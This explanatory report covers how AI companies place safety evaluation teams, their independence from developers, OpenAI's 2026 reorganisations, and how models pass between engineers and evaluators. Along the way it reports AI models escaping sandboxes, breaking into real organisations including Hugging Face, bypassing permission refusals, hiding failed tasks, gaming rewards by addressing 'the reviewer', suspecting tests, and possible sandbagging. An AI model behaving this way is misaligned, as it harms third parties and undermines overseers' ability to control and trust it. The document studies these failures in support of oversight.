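# How AI labs organise safety evaluation teams and their relations with the engineers they assess

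## What safety evaluators do and why their place in the company matters

AI companies employ safety evaluation teams to find out how the companies' own models could do serious harm. These teams test a model for dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour or weak safeguards and report the results to whoever decides on its use. The models come from development teams, the researchers and engineers who train a model, tune it or build products on it. Governments and independent organisations also run tests, but much of the work still happens inside firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026).

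Safety evaluators are in an awkward position because they can't run their tests without help from colleagues, and if they find a serious problem, they may hold up a release those colleagues have spent months on. Where a company places its evaluators therefore affects whether it learns of a danger and whether it acts on it.

### What the two sides do

Development begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing and code. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Product engineers then build the model into a chatbot, a coding tool or a service for other companies' software, usually adding filters. Throughout this process, the developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and evaluators normally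 test one of these.

Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A company reports its tests for them in a system card, the document it publishes with a model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones. This was partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below the threshold for novel weapons.

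Misaligned behaviour is conduct that a model's developers did not intend. Much of the concern is about agents, models that carry out long tasks through software tools with little supervision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the failures the company tests for, including agents that get around an explicit refusal of permission, hide from the user that they could not finish a task, or expose sensitive data. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But the new model also more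 often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent harmful uses of a capable model. Evaluators attack them to see whether they work. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises members to test the whole system as well as the underlying model, since the two behave differently. Evaluators therefore deal with product engineers as well as the researchers who trained the model.

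All of these tests can understate what a model is able to do, and tests for dangerous capabilities are affected most. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a biology test whether or not it knows the answers. Evaluators try to prevent this through elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how its staff rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training on the task, break its safeguards, and build software around it that supplies tools such as web access. The institute says it still has a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker might. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators lacked the time, computing power or know-how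 to bring it out.

A company's response to a test score depends on its frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which results call for which safeguards and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

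Internal deployment now matters as well as public release. It is a company's use of a model in its own research, development and operations, and it can start well before any customer sees the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of AI research itself, and that internal models have already evaded monitoring and escaped sandboxes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. Reporting has also started to extend beyond public releases. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but it also publishes risk reports every three to six months and has begun to add standalone accounts of misbehaviour, such as *Investigating unintended model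 actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

### What each side needs from the other

Evaluators need things that only developers have. The AI Security Institute, which works from outside the companies, has had to specify what it needs: a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse; the ability to turn safeguards on and off; access for further training; and regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best. In November 2026, OpenAI offered four outside assessors similar access, including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An in-house evaluation team needs much the same, and nearly everything it needs comes from the people whose work it is testing.

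Conversations with developers are probably the hardest thing to replace. A developer who has spent weeks with a model knows which prompts and tools get good work out of it, and which odd results come from a bug in the test environment. Little of this is in the documentation. An evaluator who doesn't know it will tend to get less out of the model than it can do, and nobody can tell that from the score alone.

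Evaluators also depend on the developers' schedule. The AI Security Institute describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard round, which adds manual work, takes one to two weeks. The deepest round, with full expert attacks and sometimes studies of human users, takes several weeks. If a checkpoint arrives ten days before launch, there is no time for the deepest round, even if early results are worrying. The institute saves time by preparing its experiments and draft reports before it receives a model, but this cannot make up for a late start.

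Developers need clearance for their models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" level requires safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that it required stronger safeguards. By then, OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The demand for clearance is also moving earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run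 continues, which would make continued training depend on evaluators' evidence.

Safety evaluators help developers find the causes of problems in a model, as well as judging whether it is fit for release. OpenAI, for example, tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to investigate which parts of training cause it. Developers want this information because a model that deceives its users is also a bad product. The two sides have good reason to cooperate for most of a model's life, and tension arises when a result threatens a release date.

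### Four kinds of independence

People who call for "independent" evaluation can mean at least four things by it, and an evaluator may have one without the others.

Independence of reporting line means that evaluators do not answer to the people whose work they assess. If the evaluators' manager reports to the head of model development, who has the most to lose from a bad result, that person can influence how the result is written up and whether anyone else sees it. Reporting lines differ between companies, and some companies have changed theirs more than once.

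Budget independence depends on who decides how many evaluators there are, how much computing power they get and how long they can test. In-house teams never have it fully, because the company pays for everything. But the company can take these decisions away from the managers whose models are being tested. Outside evaluators are not necessarily more independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that a company agrees to from those it commissions and pays for, and finds that the company controls the terms in both cases.

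Even an evaluator who reports to the board and has plenty of money may see only what developers choose to show. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they speak to. Charnock and colleagues propose a workable standard: evaluators should get whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer should tell them that reason.

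Career independence depends on who decides an evaluator's pay, promotion and next post, and on whether an unwelcome report can damage any of them. An evaluator who hopes to move into model development next year has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if the evaluation team reports to someone else. Dismissals show this dependence more directly. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risk of leaving oversight to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so this is an advocate's reading, but employees can draw the same conclusion from a dismissal whatever the company's reasons were.

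Evaluators often have one of these kinds of independence without another. METR's staff do not depend on OpenAI for promotion, but when METR and another non-profit investigated an incident there in the summer of 2026, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. An evaluator working among OpenAI's own researchers would have had far better access but much less protection.

Some critics think that no internal arrangement can work. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that evaluation by developers is structurally incapable of ensuring safety because developers have a commercial interest in deployment. That interest is real, but the paper's evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Much of its data concerns how few organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, which is a different failing from biased testing beforehand.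 Outside evaluators cannot ensure safety either, since the AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for independent tests to certify a model as safe. It is more useful to compare arrangements by how many dangers they miss.

### Find, report, act

A company stops a danger in three steps: evaluators find it, they report it without understating it, and a decision-maker acts on the report.

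Finding safety problems requires a good test and somebody to examine what it produced. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security testing. The evidence was already in the test transcripts, but Anthropic discovered it in a retrospective review that began only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident.

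A safety report works best when it tells the decision-maker how bad the problem is and how sure the evaluators are, without anyone softening either point. Reports can fall short of this even if nobody lies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a deployment date. Reliance on judgement can also weaken a report. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether a new model has crossed a threshold, though the same post accepts most of the resulting decisions. As a partial remedy, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that safety reports present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions.

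Action may mean delaying a model, restricting who can use it, adding a safeguard or halting training, and all of these have drawbacks for the company. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Companies sometimes accept such drawbacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company needed more time to strengthen its protections before releasing a new model, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (*Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới*, 2026).

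Let F be the chance that evaluators find a real danger, R the chance that they report it at full strength once they have found it, and A the chance that the decision-maker acts once the report arrives. The chance that the company stops the danger is then

F × R × A.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose evaluators find 80% of dangers, report 90% of those without understating them, and see action on 90% of those reports. Although each step usually works, about 35% of dangers get through, because 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. Of every 100 dangers, evaluators miss 20, another 8 are understated in the report, and about 7 are reported in full but the decision-maker doesn't act on them.

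The formula omits some ways a danger can still be caught or acted on. A watered-down report sometimes prompts action anyway, and users or outside testers may discover a danger the evaluators missed before it does much damage. The formula also omits false alarms. A company could push all three factors close to 1 by treating every odd result as an emergency, but its developers would soon stop believing its evaluators.

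It is hard to settle where evaluators should sit in the company because a structure that raises one factor in the formula can lower the other. If a company moves its evaluators away from the development teams, they may feel freer to report bad news, which raises R, but they may also hear less about the model and elicit less from it, which lowers F. Moving them closer can do the opposite. Because the factors multiply, a fall of one eleventh in F cancels a gain of one tenth in R, and a company that monitors only how frankly its evaluators write will not notice the fall.

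Other hazardous industries faced this problem long before AI companies did, and some handled it well enough that researchers study them as a class, called high-reliability organisations. These organisations run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the usual examples.

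## Where evaluation teams sit and to whom they report

An AI company can keep its safety evaluators apart from the people who build the models, put them inside the research organisation, divide the testing among specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other areas of risk, or combine these approaches. OpenAI's arrangements are the best documented and have changed often. OpenAI now has a leader for each area of risk, and these leaders report to a head of safety, who reports to a research executive.

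### Three ways to place evaluators

In separate evaluation, the evaluators report to someone other than the head of model development. If a test shows two weeks before a launch that the model could help someone make a pathogen, the first executive to hear of it isn't responsible for the launch and has little reason to tone the finding down. A separate team also makes it clear whose job it was to warn of a danger. OpenAI's Preparedness team used to have that role, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), so regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff knew which team to hold responsible.

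The same article also gives the case against a central team. The people who know a model best don't write its assessment, and the company may file the team's warnings without acting on them. Developers also change a model's training from week to week, and an evaluator in another department may learn of a change only after seeing an odd result.

Integrated evaluation puts the evaluators within the research or development line, where they can object while a problem is still easy to fix. If a scoring procedure is rewarding a model for hiding failed tasks, an evaluator who attends the training team's meetings might notice within days, and the team can correct the procedure and resume from an earlier checkpoint. If the problem is found only after training has finished, fixing it may make the company miss its launch date. However, integration also makes one manager responsible for both the finding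 and the schedule. That manager might honestly believe that a worrying result is a fluke and ask for more tests, and nobody outside the department would know about the result. Critics also say that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, as TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports.

Who handles a dispute between evaluators and developers depends on how high up their reporting lines meet. If the lines meet only at the chief executive, the dispute reaches someone who also has to worry about lawsuits and the company's reputation. If they meet two levels down, a research manager can settle it alone.

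One practical reason to divide evaluation by risk area is that a person who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work usually can't judge whether its attack on a computer network would. Specialists can also sit beside the engineers who build the safeguards for their subject. TNW points out that many security organisations have moved in this direction and considered it an improvement.

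But some dangers belong to two areas at once. For example, a cybersecurity group might find that a model can break out of an ordinary sandbox when asked to, and accept this because only vetted customers will have access to that ability. A group testing for misaligned behaviour might find that the same model ignores an explicit prohibition in one task out of 500, and accept this because most such lapses are trivial. Neither finding would stop a launch. Yet a company that ran 100,000 tasks a day with this model would see about 200 ignored prohibitions a day from a system known to be capable of breaking out. Someone therefore has to be responsible for considering the two findings together.

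These numbers are invented, but the combination is plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. That took both hacking skill and a willingness to do something nobody had asked for.

### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had three safety teams. In a talk called *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the head of one of them explained how they divided the work. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, and Superalignment dealt with "bad AIs doing bad things to people". Preparedness covered the rest, mainly how the harm that bad actors could do with AI was changing and what might contain it.

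The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* instead describes a division by model generation, in which Safety Systems looked after current models, Preparedness evaluated new ones, and Superalignment prepared for superintelligent systems that did not exist yet. The two descriptions mostly agree, but a current model that misbehaves on its own would belong to Superalignment on the first account and to Safety Systems on the second. This difference can't have mattered much in 2023, when models did little without a person prompting them at each step, but it matters much more for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

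OpenAI's Preparedness team had the clearest duty to evaluate. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, told a US Senate forum that OpenAI was driving its work on catastrophic risk through this team. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, made the team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting. It also required the team to call on Safety Systems, Security, Superalignment and Policy Research and collate their recommendations.

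The framework also required Preparedness to send regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised OpenAI's management and board. The team's findings therefore had to go to people other than its own managers. Such a requirement can partly make up for a bad reporting line, but only if the reports are complete when they leave the team, and the team's manager still has some influence over what they include.

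OpenAI began closing safety teams in 2024. It had announced Superalignment in 2023 and pledged 20% of the company's computing power to it, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as head of the team for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for it, and OpenAI absorbed his team into others, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. In February 2026, the company disbanded Mission Alignment after 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

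News reports tend to list these closures together, which makes them look more alike than they were. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer describes it as a team created to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Superalignment, by contrast, was preparing for future systems. The closures are fair evidence that OpenAI was losing interest in separate teams for long-term questions, but weaker evidence about the testing of models for release, which was mostly the work of Preparedness and Safety Systems.

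Johannes Heidecke took over OpenAI's Safety Systems team in 2024, and his work came to include model alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and the preparedness evaluations. One head of the Preparedness team left the post and returned to engineering. In February 2026, OpenAI hired a new head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic.

### The merger with research in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who was already vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, and Johannes Heidecke, the safety chief, told colleagues that he was leaving. These details come from a Wired article, relayed by ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026). Glaese reports to Chen, according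 to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary critical of the change. If that is right, OpenAI has integrated evaluation, with the evaluators reporting through Jain and Glaese to the executive in charge of the research that produces the models.

Chen's stated reason was that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The argument has merit because evaluators who see a model only at the end can approve it, delay it or ask for another filter, but can't easily change how it was trained.

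Chen also wrote in the memo that the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models much faster and its release cycles had become much shorter. Both sides can use this point. The deepest tests take several weeks, so a company that releases models in quick succession can't leave testing until the end, and evaluators who start during training need to be close to it. But faster releases also make any given finding more likely to threaten a release date, and Chen is now responsible for the finding as well as the model.

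Glaese has a less obvious conflict. As head of alignment, she was responsible for training models to behave well, and she now also oversees the people who test whether that training worked. Heidecke's old job had already included both kinds of work, but the merger moved the conflict up a level, to an executive who also has research to run.

The July change may have been smaller than it looked. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, relaying a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier handed direct oversight of safety to Chen. If this second-hand account is accurate, safety was already under Chen, the chief research officer, and the July memo put Glaese between Chen and safety. TNW also counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

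Preparedness seemed to survive all this. OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness when the merger became public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to TNW's summary, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its responsibilities, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro was staying to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The company called the change "streamlining", which Dent (2026) also reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

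ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW, which had published its article without asking OpenAI for comment, put the denial at the top of the article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

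Both accounts say that different senior people are in charge of different risks, and neither suggests that OpenAI stopped assessing catastrophic risk. They differ on whether a team called Preparedness still exists. The disagreement may partly be about wording, since a company could use the name for three specialists with a common manager, while a reporter could fairly say the team is gone once its head has moved to a narrower job and its work belongs to other teams.

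It is also unclear where the specialists work. According to TNW's original article, senior people inside the teams that ship the product make the decisions. According to OpenAI's statement, those people report to the head of safety. Both could be true, because big companies often seat an employee with one team and have them report to another. In that case, a cybersecurity evaluator who sits with product engineers is much better protected if Jain decides their promotion than if the product team does.

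It's also unclear who now combines the findings. The 2023 framework assigned that job to the Preparedness team. If the team no longer does it, the job probably falls to Jain, who also runs safety for a company that releases models more and more often. She could delegate it, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly that she has.

TNW emphasises the timing. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up the team only weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In early August, it slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities appeared to reach the company's critical threshold. TNW acknowledges that this sequence doesn't prove a connection. If anything, the slowdown counts slightly in favour of the new arrangement, since OpenAI still held back a valuable model. But this is only one case, and much of the testing behind it may have started before the reorganisation.

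The reporting line that OpenAI described in August seems to have lasted through the autumn. Jain, who was interim head of safety systems in July, was described as "our head of safety" by the time of the denial. But OpenAI lost more safety staff. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that it had dismissed three safety researchers, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reported that David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, had resigned.

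Whichever structure is best, reorganising this often does harm, because each change breaks some of the evaluators' contacts with developers. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as those models were escaping their sandboxes. Frequent change also makes it hard to learn how well each structure works. Scandinaro had run Preparedness for about five months when his job changed, too short a time to show whether the arrangement was catching dangers.

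### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook went through a similar dispute six years earlier. Its central civic integrity team worked on election misinformation and other ways the platform could harm political life. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, the company broke up the team and moved its staff elsewhere. On 6 January 2021, a crowd that had organised partly on Facebook stormed the US Capitol.

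Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the team, later gave thousands of internal documents to the press and to regulators. In October 2021, she told *60 Minutes* that when Facebook broke up the team, she stopped trusting the company to spend what was needed to keep the platform safe. Facebook replied much as OpenAI did in 2026. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity work, said the company had not disbanded the team but had merged it into a larger central one, so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems, such as false health information.

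An internal Facebook review of the movement to overturn the 2020 US election result, leaked in spring 2021, found that the company had judged groups and pages one at a time. Many of them broke no rule badly enough for Facebook to remove them, and staff were slow to treat them as parts of one movement. Dividing AI evaluation by risk area has the same weakness, because each specialist can reach a reasonable verdict on one part of the danger without anyone judging the whole.

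The breakup should not be blamed for the riot, because the movement grew quickly in November, while the civic integrity team still existed, and Facebook also relaxed some emergency measures after the election. The two cases also differ in where the specialists went. Facebook says it moved its specialists into a bigger central team, whereas OpenAI's went to several existing teams, according to the Financial Times. The clearest lesson is that a reorganisation can damage employees' trust even when the work continues. Facebook kept many of the same people working on the same problems, but at least one of them took the change as proof that the company no longer cared. Employees who believe this may report less, or report to journalists instead.

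### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has placed evaluation work in more than one part of the company at once. Its Frontier Red Team tests models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. In 2025, the team sat on the policy side under Jack Clark, a co-founder, and so outside the research organisation. Alignment researchers within the research organisation have done much of the testing for misaligned behaviour. They also develop ways of making models behave better.

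The split makes some sense. Evaluators draw on outside expertise in biology or security to test whether a model can help make a weapon, and the results are of immediate interest to governments, the policy staff's main contacts. To test whether a model conceals its intentions, evaluators draw on detailed knowledge of how its developers trained it.

In August 2024, Google DeepMind's safety team wrote that the people who ran dangerous-capability evaluations were in a group called Frontier Safety. This group was part of a larger safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, which also trained the company's Gemini models to behave safely. The evaluators' manager worked only on safety but, as at OpenAI, was also responsible for some of the work being tested.

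| Company | Evaluators | Superior | Account and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement | Saachi Jain, head of safety, under Mia Glaese | ThePrint, July 2026; ETV Bharat, August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, for dangerous capabilities | Jack Clark, on the policy side | Press accounts, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety, for dangerous capabilities | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment | The safety team's own post, August 2024 |

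The accounts of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are older than those of OpenAI, and either company may have moved its teams since.

Anthropic also has a team, Alignment Stress-Testing, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's own evaluations and safety arguments. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, announced the team in January 2024. When Anthropic published a trial report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage (a model secretly working against the people it is meant to serve), it also published the team's review of the report.

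METR reviewed the same report from outside in October 2025. METR's *Featured Research* lists later reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026, and of the section on automated AI research in the company's February 2026 risk report. In March 2026, METR also tested whether it could beat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but companies including Anthropic give it access to models and let it use them for free.

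This kind of review avoids part of the problem with separate evaluation. A reviewer works mainly from a written argument and its supporting evidence, and so needs much less day-to-day help from developers than someone trying to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic can therefore keep its reviewers separate from development without weakening its tests, and the evaluators have a reason to write frankly if they know that colleagues will look for what they left out. But reviewers can't make up for a bad test. If the evaluators never got the model to show a dangerous ability, the report won't mention it, and a reviewer who reads only the report is unlikely to guess that it exists.

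## How a model moves between engineers and evaluators

A model passes back and forth between developers and evaluators several times before release. The developers hand over a checkpoint, the evaluators test it, the developers dispute the results or fix the problem, and the evaluators test again if there is time. Companies rarely publish the whole sequence for a single model, but their system cards and incident reports from 2026 cover most of it.

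### From early checkpoints to first results

The development team decides which checkpoints the evaluators see, and when. Problems found early are easier to undo. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that showed neither behaviour.

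An early test can also give false reassurance, because some abilities appear late in training and the developers may later discard the checkpoint that was tested.

Evaluators choose their tests while the model is still being trained. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to vary the wording of prompts, because small changes can shift scores substantially, and to test ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks. It also recommends that they consider measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. The conclusion can depend on the comparison chosen, since biology answers that look alarming compared with a search engine's results might look unremarkable compared with the answers of a model from the previous month.

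Evaluators control the list of tests, but they can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Several of its models turned out to behave badly in that situation.

The evaluators then need computing power. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It gave its models a range of working budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join other agents on an unauthorised message board. A team with a fraction of the computing power might have seen much less of this behaviour in the same model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep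 up* reported in July 2026 that outside testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly hit its usage cap.

Even with good elicitation, evaluators learn less from a test once a model gets nearly everything right, because the test can't show how far the ability extends. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company's best tests for automated AI research had reached this point. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

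### The developers' challenge and the fix

When the first results come back, the developers ask whether they are accurate, often with good reason. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July 2026. If those 198 are impossible, the highest possible score is 78%, and an evaluator who didn't know this would underrate a model that scored 75%. A bad safety score can also be a false alarm. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one such score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit translating it.

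Developers have more reason to question a bad result than a good one. If a company checks only the alarming scores for mistakes, most of the remaining mistakes will make the model look safer than it is, even if every check is honest.

Anthropic's automated monitors flag reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring procedures on which a model practises, if they reward cheating or don't work properly. A person then decides whether each flag is correct. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false positives and left flawed environments in training. The reviewers may have been overloaded, or they may have deferred to the colleagues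 who built the environments.

If a finding survives the challenge, the developers usually choose the fix. Retraining can deal with the cause, but it takes longer than adding a filter or changing the system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation), and it may change other behaviour. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt of its own chat service, and left the training fixes for future models. Companies that build on a model write their own system prompts, so they don't automatically get such a fix.

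After a fix, the evaluators should repeat the tests rather than adjust the old scores. They should include the tests the model passed the first time, because a fix can have side effects. After publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic discovered that the model had reached some answers on BrowseComp, a test of web research, in unintended ways. For the model working alone, the company marked three answers as wrong without running the test again. For a team of agents, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, and the agents still solved eight of them. Both scores fell by only 0.24 percentage points, so the choice of method mattered little here. But if the test had been for a dangerous ability, adjusting the score would have hidden what a rerun would have revealed.

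### The tested model and the released model

The model that customers get may differ from the one the evaluators tested. OpenAI disclosed this unusually clearly in its December 2024 system card for o1. It had run its tests for catastrophic risk on a near-final checkpoint and released a later one, judging the changes in between small enough for the earlier results to apply.

Companies still relied on this kind of judgement in 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of how it checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 refused to cooperate with dangerous-capability tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Staff drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a further version. The sample gave them plenty of evidence, but a good result for the mixture could hide a problem that affected only the final snapshot. For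 the June release, Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 resisted malicious attacks while working as an agent, and applied the result to Fable 5 "by extension".

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations between users and GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. The requests were realistic, but they came from people who hadn't yet tried anything that only GPT-5.5 could do.

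Companies also save work by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. The argument is reasonable, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. On 24 July 2026, the date on the Opus 5 card, Anthropic staff identified the three break-ins at real organisations, one of them by Mythos 5. Three weeks later, according to ai.rud.is, the company's risk report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In its next system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the incidents had left it less certain about the risk.

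The written report comes last, so every earlier delay leaves less time for it. Anthropic had another of its models review a near-final draft of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. The main criticism was that the company had prepared the assessment under time pressure, with some questions still open and less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed, according to allthings.how. Small errors also get through. Six days after publishing the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected one test's budget from one million tokens (fragments of text) to no limit. Readers of the first version would have thought the model had much less room to work.

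### Too little time

Complaints about rushed testing predate these models. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests for GPT-4o into one week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for assessments that had once taken months. The company said it had become more efficient, partly through automation.

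Both reports relied largely on anonymous sources. Automation can do in a day what used to take a week, but it helps less with dangers that people find by getting to know a model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing.

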